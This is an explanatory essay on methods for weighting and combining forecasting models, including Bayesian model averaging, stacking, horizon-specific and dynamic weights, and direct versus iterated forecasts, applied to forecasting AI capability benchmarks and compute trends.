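Each factor is a *predictive density*, the density that the model gave to the next observation using only the earlier ones. The same factorization holds for any number of observations, so the log of the marginal likelihood is the sum of the model's one-step-ahead log scores. Lavine, Lindon and West conclude in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models* (2020) that these weights reward only one-step accuracy, and that a model with a high score may be "hopeless" several steps ahead.

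In the example, one step is a quarter. The recent-scores model averaged −1 per quarter and the compute-only model −1.2, so the compute-only model typically assigned about 18% less density to the next quarter's outcome. Over 20 quarters, that small disadvantage reduced its weight to 1%. The calculation never tested forecasts for two or ten years ahead.

The random walk from the error formula shows how this can mislead. Suppose one model has the right yearly slope, and another has a slope that is off by half a typical yearly shock but uses recent scores to make its quarterly errors 10% smaller. The slope error is small over one quarter, so after five years of quarterly data the model with the wrong slope would typically have almost four times the weight. Ten years ahead, its slope error alone would add up to five typical yearly shocks, compared with typically about 3.2 from noise.

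Neither model in that comparison has both the right slope and the recent scores. A candidate with both would forecast best at every distance and would eventually get nearly all the weight. One-step weights are therefore a problem for long forecasts mainly because every candidate is wrong in some way, and some errors hardly show over one step. One remedy is to score each model's past forecasts at the horizon being forecast.

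### When every candidate is wrong

Statisticians call a problem *M-closed* if the true model is among the candidates, and *M-open* if it isn't and nobody can write it down. BMA weights each model by its probability of being the true one, so strictly the weights make sense only in the M-closed case. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022) includes the M-closed assumption in its definition of a model-averaged forecast, and *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) argues that a major assumption behind BMA can limit its usefulness in the social sciences. AI forecasting is surely M-open, since nobody thinks that a regression on release date and compute is the real process that produces AI capabilities.

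In an M-open problem, BMA still weights the models as if one of them were true. As data accumulate, the weight of the model with the best average log score approaches 1, even if a mixture would forecast better. If the three models in the example kept the same average scores for another 20 quarters, the weight of the recent-scores model would rise from 0.72 to 0.88.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve with a mean of 3.4 and eight candidate models, which are bell curves of the same shape with whole-number means from 1 to 8. BMA eventually puts all its weight on the model with a mean of 3, but before then it can strongly favor a worse model. With 50 observations, chance variation would make BMA prefer the model with a mean of 4 in about a quarter of datasets, even though 4 is further from the true mean.

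Steel accepts that the M-open case is more realistic in economics but doesn't think it rules out BMA. He reads the prior as a belief about which models are useful proxies for the real process, and cites the argument that a mixture can approximate processes that no single candidate can. BMA also has a good forecasting record. For example, it predicted economic growth substantially better than the single most probable model.

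This is a reasonable defence of averaging over selection, but it is weaker evidence that BMA's weights are the best ones to use. Most of the favourable comparisons Steel lists are with single models. The theoretical guarantees he describes assume that the data come from the candidate models in proportion to their prior probabilities. If that assumption fails, BMA's uncertainty ranges may be wrong. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, classes BMA as a method with no coverage guarantee, so a 90% range need not contain the outcome 90% of the time.

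### Correlated predictors share the weight

Many predictors of AI progress measure nearly the same thing. Since release date partly stands in for compute, a model with one and a model with the other will often make almost identical forecasts. Suppose BMA gives these probabilities, again invented:

| Predictors in the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| Release date only | 0.46 |
| Compute only | 0.46 |
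| Both | 0.06 |

Each of the two predictors has an inclusion probability of 0.52, barely above the 0.5 it had before the data. The probability that at least one of them belongs in the model is 0.98, so the individual figures don't justify dropping both. With three or four near-copies, each could have a low inclusion probability even though the forecast would be much worse if all of them were left out.

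A low inclusion probability therefore doesn't show that a variable is irrelevant. In the three-model example, compute's inclusion probability of 0.28 means only that compute probably adds little to a one-quarter forecast that already uses recent scores. Compute may well have caused those scores to rise.

Steel's survey covers several ways to detect this. One is to divide the probability that both predictors are in the model by the probability that exactly one is. Here the ratio is 0.06/0.92, or about 0.07, which is far enough below 1 to suggest that the two are substitutes. In two datasets on economic growth, substitutes were much more common than predictors that belonged together, although most of them were fairly unimportant for growth.

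Near-copies can also give one idea too much weight overall. Suppose the candidates are four benchmark indices and investment, each with a prior inclusion chance of 0.5. The forecaster is then assuming a 94% chance that at least one benchmark index belongs in the model, but only a 50% chance that investment does. Duplicate models cause the same problem. When Yao and colleagues added a second copy of the model with a mean of 4, BMA in effect doubled that model's prior weight. A *dilution prior* corrects for this by reducing the prior probability of similar models, for example by giving each theory the same total probability regardless of how many variables represent it. The forecaster then has to decide which variables belong to the same theory, which is often debatable for AI.

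### Stacking

The main alternative to BMA is *stacking*, which looks for the mixture of models that would have forecast best and doesn't ask which model is true. In the version that Yao and colleagues developed, the weights w_k are the ones that maximise

(1/T) Σ_i log [ Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_(−i), M_k) ]

with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to one. Here y_(−i) means all the data except observation *i*, so each model has to predict a point that it has not seen. For a series that changes over time, a forecaster would normally use only the data from before each point.

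BMA adds up each model's log scores separately and then compares the totals, while stacking averages the models' forecasts for each observation before taking the logarithm. A model that is usually mediocre can therefore keep a substantial weight under stacking if it does well on observations that the others predict badly.

Suppose a recent-scores model gives the outcome a density of 0.5 in 18 quarters out of 20, but only 0.01 in the two quarters when a new training method causes a jump. A compute model gives 0.3 in all 20. BMA gives the compute model a weight of 0.08, and stacking gives it 0.22. If the same pattern continues for another 20 quarters, the compute model's BMA weight falls below 0.01, but its stacking weight stays at 0.22 because the best mixture hasn't changed.

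In the bell-curve example, stacking keeps a combination of models with an average close to 3.4, and adding duplicates doesn't change its forecast. Yao and colleagues also ran simulations with 15 predictors that each had a weak effect. When every candidate model contained just one of them, stacking forecast better than BMA, and BMA's advantage over picking one model disappeared as the sample grew. A second simulation included the true model, as BMA's central assumption requires. With large samples almost every other method found it, but BMA did not, because of the vague priors on the coefficients. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also reports evidence that stacking can be more robust, possibly because it tests each model on data left out of the fitting.

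*Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018) notes, as Yao and colleagues concede, that stacking cannot reproduce every possible true distribution because it takes a weighted average of the candidate distributions. For instance, any mixture of bell curves with means of 3 and 4 is wider than the true curve centred on 3.4. A more practical limit is that stacking needs a fair amount of data. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and their estimates of out-of-sample accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. A model with six parameters would therefore need at least 30 observations, which is more than most AI series have.

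Stacking by itself also doesn't make the weights suitable for long forecasts. If it scores predictions of the next quarter, it finds the best mixture for that horizon.

### Equal weights

The simplest alternative is to give every model the same weight. Equal weighting ignores evidence about which models forecast well, yet Wang and colleagues conclude from five decades of research that it is hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series. Forecasters call the success of equal weights the *forecast combination puzzle*, because weights estimated from past performance should do better, at least with unlimited data.

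This is largely because the weights contain error. A forecaster with a short record may give a large weight to a model that was lucky, which equal weighting avoids. Equal weights also perform better when conditions change, since the model that was best in the past may not be best in future. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend simple averages when there is little historical data. They cite work finding that weights chosen to maximise the log score, as in stacking, performed poorly unless the record was long enough.

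In the three-model example, equal weights would raise the combined forecast from 60.7 to 64, because the compute-only model would count for a third instead of a hundredth. Whether this improves the forecast depends on whether the compute-only model is good enough to include. Simple averages work best when the individual forecasts are accurate and make different errors, and adding inaccurate forecasts can make the average worse. Equal weights would therefore be a poor choice for averaging all of the million models that 20 predictors allow. They are much easier to defend for a few carefully chosen models, such as one based on recent scores and another based on compute.

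## Making the weights depend on the forecast horizon

Ordinary BMA weights depend only on one-step accuracy. For a two-year forecast, a forecaster can instead use each model to forecast two years ahead from every past date, then weight the models by how accurate those forecasts were. Three-month forecasts get separate weights, calculated from three-month scores.

Let *h* now be the number of steps between a forecast and its outcome, so that *h* = 8 means two years in quarterly data. The score of model M_k at that distance is

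S_k(h) = Σ_t log p(y_(t+h) | y_1, ..., y_t, M_k)

and its weight is

w_k(h) = P(M_k) e^(S_k(h)) / Σ_i P(M_i) e^(S_i(h))

At *h* = 1, this is the BMA formula. Suppose the three invented models of AI software skill have 24-month scores of −40, −37 and −36. With equal priors, the same calculation as before gives the 24-month weights below.

| Model | 3-month score | 3-month weight | 24-month score | 24-month weight |
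|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent scores only | −20 | 0.72 | −40 | 0.01 |
| Recent scores and compute | −21 | 0.27 | −37 | 0.27 |
| Compute only | −24 | 0.01 | −36 | 0.72 |

The inclusion probability of recent benchmark scores falls from 0.99 to 0.28, and that of training compute rises from 0.28 to 0.99, although the data and candidate predictors are the same in both cases.

There is less evidence for the 24-month weights. Twenty quarters contain only 13 outcomes that a model could have forecast eight quarters earlier, even counting one forecast made before the data began, and the forecasts overlap, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent tests would. The compute-only model assigned each outcome about 36% more probability density on average than the recent-scores model did, but with so few outcomes, that difference could easily be luck.

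### Predictive-likelihood weights

Andersson and Karlsson (2007), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination for VAR Models*, proposed weights of this kind for a somewhat different reason. They wanted to combine vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast each of several variables from the past values of all of them. If someone forecasting economic growth adds jobless claims to a VAR, the marginal likelihood also depends on how well the model forecasts jobless claims, even if the forecaster only cares about growth. Andersson and Karlsson therefore score each model only on its forecasts of the target variable, at whatever lead times the forecaster chooses.

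Their method splits the record in two. The forecaster estimates each model's coefficients on the first part, then calculates the density the model gives to each outcome in the second part, the hold-out sample. The product of these densities is the model's *predictive likelihood*, which replaces the marginal likelihood in the formula for the weights. The final forecasts use coefficients estimated from the whole record. For forecasts more than one step ahead, there is no ready formula for the density, so Andersson and Karlsson draw thousands of plausible sets of coefficients and average the density across them.

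Splitting the data also makes BMA less sensitive to vague priors. The first part of the data narrows down the coefficients before scoring starts, so the width of the prior should hardly affect the predictive likelihood. However, as Andersson and Karlsson acknowledge, the weights are no longer strictly the probabilities that each model is true, so "inclusion probability" becomes a loose term.

They used artificial data to test which lead time to score. In one experiment, the target depended on its own past and one other variable, and the candidates also included five variables that did not belong in the model. Each optional variable had a prior inclusion probability of 0.2. The results below are averages over 100 simulated datasets, with 30 observations held out.

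| Lead times scored | Weight of the true variable | Highest weight of a false one | True model ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 1 to 4 together | 0.76 | 0.17 | 61% |
| 1, 4 and 8 together | 0.76 | 0.17 | 66% |

Scoring forecasts eight steps ahead made the true variable much harder to find. Forecast distributions become wide that far ahead, so good and bad models give the outcome similar densities. Holding out 70 observations instead of 30 raised the true variable's weight to 0.92 with one-step scoring but lowered it slightly, to 0.28, with eight-step scoring. Scoring at a single short lead time also generally gave better forecasts, although Andersson and Karlsson thought scoring several lead times together might be more robust.

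This is a serious objection to long-horizon weights, but the experiment favored one-step scoring. The true model was among the candidates and its coefficients never changed, so a variable that helped one quarter ahead was also the right one at every other horizon. The experiment did not test how the weights behave when every candidate is wrong.

Andersson and Karlsson also forecast American economic growth. They combined 988 models built from 19 series, weighting them only by their scores one quarter ahead. Their benchmark was an autoregression, which here forecast growth from its own last two values. For 2000 to 2007, the benchmark's typical error was 23% larger than the combination's one quarter ahead, but 3–5% smaller at five to eight quarters. The one-quarter weights could produce this pattern, but so could a lack of information about growth beyond a year. Andersson and Karlsson did not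 repeat the exercise with eight-quarter scores, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The comparison also rests on only 23 to 30 forecasts at each horizon.

### Adaptive variable selection

Lavine, Lindon and West developed a more general method, *adaptive variable selection* (AVS), partly because they doubted that a true model was worth looking for. Lavine and colleagues replace the usual probabilities with *Gibbs model probabilities*:

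P(M | data up to time *t*) ∝ P(M) e^(τ s_t(M))

Here s_t(M) is any score that measures what the forecaster cares about, and τ sets how much the score counts relative to the prior. With τ = 1 and one-step log scores, the result is BMA.

Lowering τ makes the weights more equal. In the three-model example, the 24-month weights are 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72 at τ = 1. At τ = 1/8 they are 0.24, 0.35 and 0.40, and at τ = 0 each model gets a third. A forecaster who distrusts a short record can therefore choose a low τ to keep the weights nearly equal while still using the scores. Lavine and colleagues kept τ at 1 for scores at a single forecast horizon.

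For forecasts *h* steps ahead, their score is

s_t(M) = Σ_j α^(t−h−j) log p(y_(j+h) | data up to *j*, M)

with *j* running from 0 to t − h. The *discount factor* α is a number just below 1 that makes old forecasts count for less. They set it at 0.98 for monthly data, so an outcome from five years ago counts about 30% as much as the latest one.

Their American inflation model has 39 candidate predictors, which gives about 550 billion possible models, far too many to score every month. AVS starts from the current best model and scores every model formed by adding, removing or swapping one predictor. It then picks one of these neighbours at random, favouring those with high scores, and repeats from there. The forecast averages over the models found this way, and the model with the highest probability usually becomes the starting point for the next month.

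Lavine and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated series with two predictors, each set at random to 1 or −1 at every step. The first predictor's coefficient was fairly steady, and the second's changed quickly. BMA's top model almost always included the second predictor, dropping it only when its coefficient came close to zero. With 25-step scoring, the top model never included it.

A predictor can have a strong, real effect on the target and still make distant forecasts worse, because the forecaster doesn't know what the effect will be by then. Suppose a coefficient varies around zero with variance *v*, and its value *h* steps from now has a correlation *r* with its value today. Using today's coefficient in the forecast adds an error with variance 2*v*(1 − *r*), while leaving the predictor out adds an error with variance *v*, so including it helps only if *r* is above 0.5. If the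 correlation falls by 5% per step, including the predictor adds an error variance of 0.1*v* one step ahead, but 1.4*v* at 25 steps.

In the simulation, weighting by 25-step scores surprisingly gave smaller errors than BMA at every distance from 1 to 25 steps. But this result came from a single artificial series in which the forecaster knew the future values of both predictors. Someone forecasting AI progress wouldn't know, for example, how much compute developers will use in two years.

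The results on real data were more mixed. Lavine and colleagues forecast American inflation, consumption and the ten-year government bond yield, and evaluated the forecasts for each month from 1996 to 2016. The candidate predictors included all three series at lags of 1 to 12 months. When models were scored on their 24-month-ahead forecasts, the top models for inflation relied on longer lags, especially inflation and consumption 12 months earlier. BMA relied more on the previous month's inflation. As expected, the 24-month weights gave better forecasts than BMA at long range and worse ones at short range. Adding four more series, including wages and the price of gold, did not change this.

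BMA used the same discount factor in these comparisons, so the difference came from how far ahead the scored forecasts looked, not from giving recent data more weight. The tests support horizon-specific weights for these series, but they provide little independent evidence because 21 years contain only about ten separate two-year periods, two of which included recessions.

Some forecasters need the whole route to a distant date as well as the end point. A *path score* uses the joint density that a model gave to all the outcomes from one to *h* steps ahead:

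log p(y_(j+1), ..., y_(j+h) | data up to *j*, M)

Each such score covers *h* outcomes, so Lavine and colleagues set τ to 1/h to keep it on the same scale as a BMA score. With a 24-month path score, short-range errors were very similar to BMA's, and the path score's advantage grew with the forecast horizon. The models for bond yields kept last month's yield, an obvious short-range predictor, and added longer lags of all the series. For anyone who wants a single set of weights for AI forecasts from three months to two years, a path score looks like a sensible compromise, although nobody in these studies tried it on AI data.

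### Weights that drift over time

The discount factor in AVS comes from *dynamic model averaging* (DMA), a method that lets the weights change as new data arrive. Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, applied it to quarterly American inflation with 14 candidate predictors and therefore 16,384 models. Estimating the chance of switching from each model to every other one would require a table of about 268 million entries. DMA instead raises every model's weight to the power α before each new outcome and rescales the weights to add up to one. After the outcome, it multiplies each weight by the density that the model assigned to that outcome, and rescales again.

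With equal starting weights, a model's weight is then proportional to

Π_i [p(y_(t−i) | data up to t − i − 1, M)]^(α^i)

where *i* counts the quarters back from *t*, the quarter being forecast. At α = 0.99, a forecast from five years ago counts about 80% as much as last quarter's. At α = 0.95 it counts about 35% as much. A second factor, λ, does the same for the data that determine each model's coefficients. Setting both to 1 brings back BMA.

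Forgetting stops one model from taking all the weight. In the three-model example, the recent-scores model's lead in log score over the compute-only model grows without limit under BMA, but with α at 0.95 it never exceeds about 4. The compute-only model can therefore regain weight fairly quickly if it starts to forecast better.

A method can let a predictor's weight change over time without letting it vary with the forecast horizon, or the reverse. Suppose a new training method makes old benchmark scores less useful for predicting future ones. DMA would gradually reduce their weight, but it does not by itself make that weight differ between a three-month and a two-year forecast made on the same day. Horizon-specific weights would differ between those forecasts, but they would adapt slowly to the new training method unless they also gave less weight to older data.

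| | Scored one step ahead | Scored at the distance being forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record counts equally | BMA | Andersson and Karlsson's weights |
| Recent record counts more | DMA with one-step scores | AVS; DMA with a separate target for each distance |

Koop and Korobilis used the last of these combinations. They ran DMA separately for average inflation over the next one, four and eight quarters, so each run had its own target and its own weights. The useful predictors differed by horizon. At one quarter, the short-term government interest rate was a good predictor in the 1970s, but DMA dropped it abruptly around 1980. A survey of households' inflation expectations was of little use early on but became the dominant predictor after the mid-1980s. Both patterns also appeared at four quarters but were much less clear at eight. With the GDP deflator, one of the study's two inflation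 measures, the survey's inclusion probability never rose above 0.5 at eight quarters.

Unemployment showed the opposite pattern, mattering more at four and eight quarters ahead, particularly in the early years. One quarter ahead, it never passed 0.5 on either measure, although economists have traditionally built inflation models around it. Housing starts, the number of new homes that builders begin, were also much more important at the longer horizons. Koop and Korobilis were reluctant to explain these differences because their method is designed to find useful predictors, not causes.

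Either DMA or a variant that picks the single best model each quarter always had the best log scores, and conventional BMA scored poorly. Fast forgetting, with both forgetting factors at 0.95, worked particularly well. Di Filippo (2015) found similar results for inflation in the euro area and the United States between 1980 and 2012. These results are good evidence for letting weights change over time, but much weaker evidence for letting them change with the forecast horizon. Koop and Korobilis used a separate target for each horizon and did not check whether the one-quarter weights would have forecast eight quarters ahead just as well.

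The best type of method may also depend on the horizon. *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning* (Boaretto and Medeiros, 2023) compared simple trend models, machine learning and a survey of professional forecasters for Brazilian inflation between 2014 and mid-2022. Earlier research had found surveys hard to beat at short horizons, perhaps because professionals know things missing from the standard data. In Brazil the survey was hard to beat until the pandemic. After that, models could beat it even at short horizons, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did remarkably well at intermediate and longer ones. The period and the horizon both seem to have mattered, but the later period lasted little more than two years, which is a short test for forecasts of up to a year.

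### Direct and iterated forecasts

A forecaster who scores models at a long horizon also has to choose how each model produces its long-horizon forecasts. An *iterated* forecast applies a one-step model repeatedly, using each forecast as data for the next step. A *direct* forecast comes from a model fitted to the horizon itself, such as a regression of AI software skill on the predictors' values two years earlier. Andersson and Karlsson iterated their models and then scored the results at the horizon of interest, as did Lavine and colleagues. Koop and Korobilis fitted direct models, mainly because iterating thousands of models would have taken too much computing.

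Direct forecasts have a practical advantage when the model includes outside predictors, because they need only the predictors' current values. A forecaster who instead iterates a quarterly model of software skill that uses training compute also has to forecast compute for each quarter along the way.

Direct forecasts are also safer when the one-step model is wrong. Suppose a benchmark score fluctuates around its trend, and half of the variance is measurement noise that vanishes by the next quarter. The other half reflects real differences in skill, 95% of which carry over from one quarter to the next. A regression on the latest score alone would imply that 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%, of any deviation remains after a quarter. Iterating that eight times leaves 0.3% after two years. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.95^8, or 33%, which a direct regression would estimate correctly on average. The one-step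 model treats noise as rapid change, and iterating it repeats the error at every step. Including more past scores in the regression could average out much of the noise and improve the iterated forecast.

Theorists have generally preferred direct forecasts for this reason. With unlimited data and the same number of lags, a direct forecast can't be worse than an iterated one. But *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) found that iterated forecasts were usually more accurate in practice. It tested both methods on 170 monthly American series from 1959 to 2002, re-estimating the models each month with only the data up to that point. The table gives the average squared error of direct forecasts divided by that of iterated ones, so a figure above 1 means iterating was better.

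| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All other series, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All other series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts were clearly better only for prices, wages and money, and only when the models had few lags. Like the noisy benchmark score, those series depend on a long stretch of their own past that four lags cannot capture. Twelve lags removed nearly all of the advantage. Some version of the iterated forecast was the most accurate for 70% of the 170 series at three months and 81% at 24 months. Two-variable models gave similar results.

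Fitting a model directly to the forecast horizon helps least at the longest horizons, which Marcellino and colleagues attribute to estimation error. The outcomes used to fit a direct 24-month regression are very noisy, and its coefficients are less precise than those of a one-month model. In their data, this loss of precision outweighed the reduction in bias. To check this, they compared the two halves of the test period. Direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half, when there were more data to estimate them from.

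Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached much the same conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Iterated forecasts are more accurate when estimation error is the main problem, as it is with small samples and long horizons, while direct forecasts may be more accurate when the model is wrong about how the target changes from one period to the next.

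These results are stronger evidence against using separate coefficients for each horizon than against using separate weights. A forecaster can estimate every model one step ahead, iterate it, and use the long-range scores only to weight the models, as Lavine and colleagues did. Marcellino and colleagues mention earlier proposals to choose the number of lags in an iterated model by its errors at the horizon of interest, but they did not test them. Such a choice involves far fewer numbers than a new set of coefficients for every model, so estimation error should affect it less. The problem remains, though. In Andersson and Karlsson's simulations, eight-step scoring almost failed to identify the true variable.

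For AI, the two considerations conflict. The models are certainly wrong, which favours fitting or scoring them at the forecast horizon, but the records are short, which favours one-step estimates. For two-year forecasts, a reasonable compromise would be to iterate a few simple models and weight them by their two-year scores, with a low τ so that the weights move away from equality only when the evidence is strong. A six-year record contains no outcomes on which to fit or score a ten-year forecast.

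## Predictors for forecasts up to two years ahead

Predictors for forecasts of up to two years can be tested on at least some AI data. The most direct comparison is a backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, who measured how well release date, training compute, PC-1 and Elo ratings predicted benchmark scores. They used 38 openly available language models released between early 2023 and autumn 2024. Their six benchmarks cover instruction following, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, academic knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. None involves software work, so the backtest is only indirect evidence for the software question.

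### Six routes to a score

The simplest routes go straight from a predictor to a score:

y = σ(ax + b)

Here *x* is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, *y* is the benchmark score as a fraction, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. Pimpale and colleagues call this a one-step approach, where a step is a stage of calculation rather than a period of time. They fit the curve only to frontier models. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher, when the predictor is release date, or if no model trained with less compute scored higher, when the predictor is compute.

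The other routes pass through a measure of general capability, *z*, which is either PC-1 or the Elo rating:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

There are six routes, because each of the two starting points can lead to the score directly, through PC-1 or through Elo. Substituting the formula for *z* into the formula for *y* gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is the same kind of curve as before. Going through *z* therefore doesn't make the forecast more flexible, but it changes which data determine the curve. The straight line still comes from frontier models, with an R² above 0.91 for every combination. The S-curve comes from all the models, because Pimpale and colleagues expected a given level of capability to produce the same score whether or not a model was on the frontier. Using all the models is an advantage when there are few frontier models.

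For the backtest, they sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and tested it on the next one, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and tested it on the third, and so on.

### Predicting the score of a known model

If nobody has run a released model on a benchmark, its score can be estimated from a predictor. Pimpale and colleagues tested how accurate such estimates are for each predictor, using the model's actual value of that predictor. For PC-1, they built the index only from earlier data and left out the target benchmark. The errors below are root mean squared errors, so 0.068 means a typical miss of about 7 percentage points.

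| What the forecaster knows about the model | Error |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Release date predicts poorly because companies release strong and weak models at the same time. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.2-1B came out within days of each other in September 2024 but scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-PRO, the test of academic knowledge. Compute separates the two easily, since the larger model used roughly 140 times as much.

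Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern among much newer models. Zhu used 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) from a July 2026 leaderboard, all with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as command-line tasks and customer service, from either release timing and scale or scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The errors are in standard deviations of the target benchmark's scores, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

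| Information used | Error |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.741 |
| Average of the other scores | 0.474 |
| Three factors extracted from the other scores | 0.433 |
| The leading factor alone | 0.950 |

A plain average of other benchmarks predicted scores much better than timing and scale did. Three factors did slightly better than the average with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The leading factor alone was almost useless, so how an index is built clearly matters. Zhu's test filled in missing scores rather than forecasting future ones. It grouped models without regard to date, so newer models could help predict the scores of older ones.

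### Predicting the best model at a future date

To forecast the score of a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster needs to model every step from date or compute to score. Pimpale and colleagues tested this full sequence only on frontier models.

| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
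| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the weakest predictor of a known model's score, yet the two best forecasting methods start from it. One reason is that this test excludes weak models. The date predicts the score of the best model available in September 2024 far better than the score of any one model released that month. Date also reflects improvements in algorithms, whereas forecasting from a curve fitted to the compute of older models means assuming that later models will use compute no more efficiently.

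Release date has an even greater advantage in practice, because someone forecasting software skill for October 2028 knows the date but has to guess how much compute developers will use. After two years, compute will be 25 times today's level if it grows fivefold a year, but only nine times if it grows threefold. The backtest used each test model's actual compute, so the errors in the table's compute column leave out this uncertainty and are smaller than a real forecaster could expect.

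These results only partly favor release date, however. Compute was slightly better at predicting the score directly, and the two columns probably cover partly different models, because a model can be on the frontier for its date without being on the frontier for its compute. The error of 0.197 for predicting the score from compute through Elo is surprisingly large. Elo ratings depend on how much people like a model's answers, which may depend heavily on the later stages of training that the compute figure omits.

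Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from date through Elo for their own forecasts, although PC-1 had done better. Nearly all leading models had a public Elo rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. Elo also has no ceiling, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models get nearly everything right on its component benchmarks. But an Elo rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool. A model forecast to reach 1,400 next year would earn that rating against today's models, but its actual rating next year may differ.

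### Where compute still helps

Compute remains a useful predictor of what models can achieve when the forecaster knows the compute budget. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They used earlier generations to estimate a boundary near the top of the range of scores for each amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether the expected share of later models stayed below it. The error in that share was under 2% on four of six tasks. In mathematics, however, the boundary kept rising as newer models scored higher with the same compute. Software may well follow the same pattern, because computers can check the answers in both fields and developers have concentrated on training for such tasks.

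But outsiders rarely know how much compute was used to train a leading model, even after its release. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 selected systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a measured task horizon, and those seven are too few and too similar in age to show what compute contributes. The gaps also aren't random, because many of the companies at the frontier are among those that disclose least. An insider who knows the plans for the next training run would have good reason to give compute more weight than the public data can justify.

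### What the backtest can't show

The backtest includes very few frontier models. In Pimpale and colleagues' published data, only nine of the 38 models are on the date frontier for MMLU-PRO, as they define it, and only four of those were released late enough to test a forecast. One unusual model could therefore change the ranking of the routes. The gap between PC-1 and Elo as intermediate steps (0.082 against 0.095) is probably too small to matter.

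The forecasts were also short. Some test windows lasted only two months, and judging by the release dates, no test model came out more than about five months after the data used to predict it. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. They also averaged the errors over all the windows, so the backtest doesn't compare accuracy across forecast horizons. It reasonably supports starting from release date when forecasting the next quarter. Using the same approach to forecast two years ahead also requires assuming that the trend in PC-1 or Elo will stay linear.

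The same error in predicted capability also produces a smaller error in benchmark score when the score is near the ceiling. Because of the S-curve, a small capability error changes the predicted score by an amount proportional to y(1 − y), where y is the score as a fraction. An error that moves the prediction by 2.5 points when the score is 50% moves it by only about 0.5 points when the score is 95%. A method can therefore appear to improve only because its test models score closer to the ceiling. Measuring forecast errors on a capability index avoids this.

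### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a predictor

The ECI links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both. Suppose a model scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the model's capability is then one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new benchmark's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. If an older model scores 50% on the old benchmark and a later one scores 50% on the new benchmark, the later model is two units more capable, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

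Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. To link the benchmarks more reliably, they include only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The ECI's two anchor models, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on this scale, so one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

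The index was also a fairly good predictor of METR's task horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, although it is the benchmark closest to software work. These comparisons use few models, so the ranking of individual benchmarks is uncertain.

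Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line for three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, a gain equal to three jumps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Their conversion to the task horizon is

task horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability. The top and bottom of the growth interval imply task horizons that differ by a factor of 1.2 after three months and five after two years.

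Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024, a date they chose as a hard test. The extended trend slightly underestimated the next year of progress, probably because the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 series, appeared that month. Adding data from before 2023 made the backtest less accurate, because progress had been slower then.

### The current rate and the break of 2024

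According to Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026, the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models, which starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, was about 6 points a year. A forecast that extends an older trend can therefore be much too low when a new training method arrives.

| Date | Older line extended | Best model so far | Shortfall |
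|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 134.5 | 142.7 (o1) | 8 |
| End of 2025 | 140.9 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 14 |
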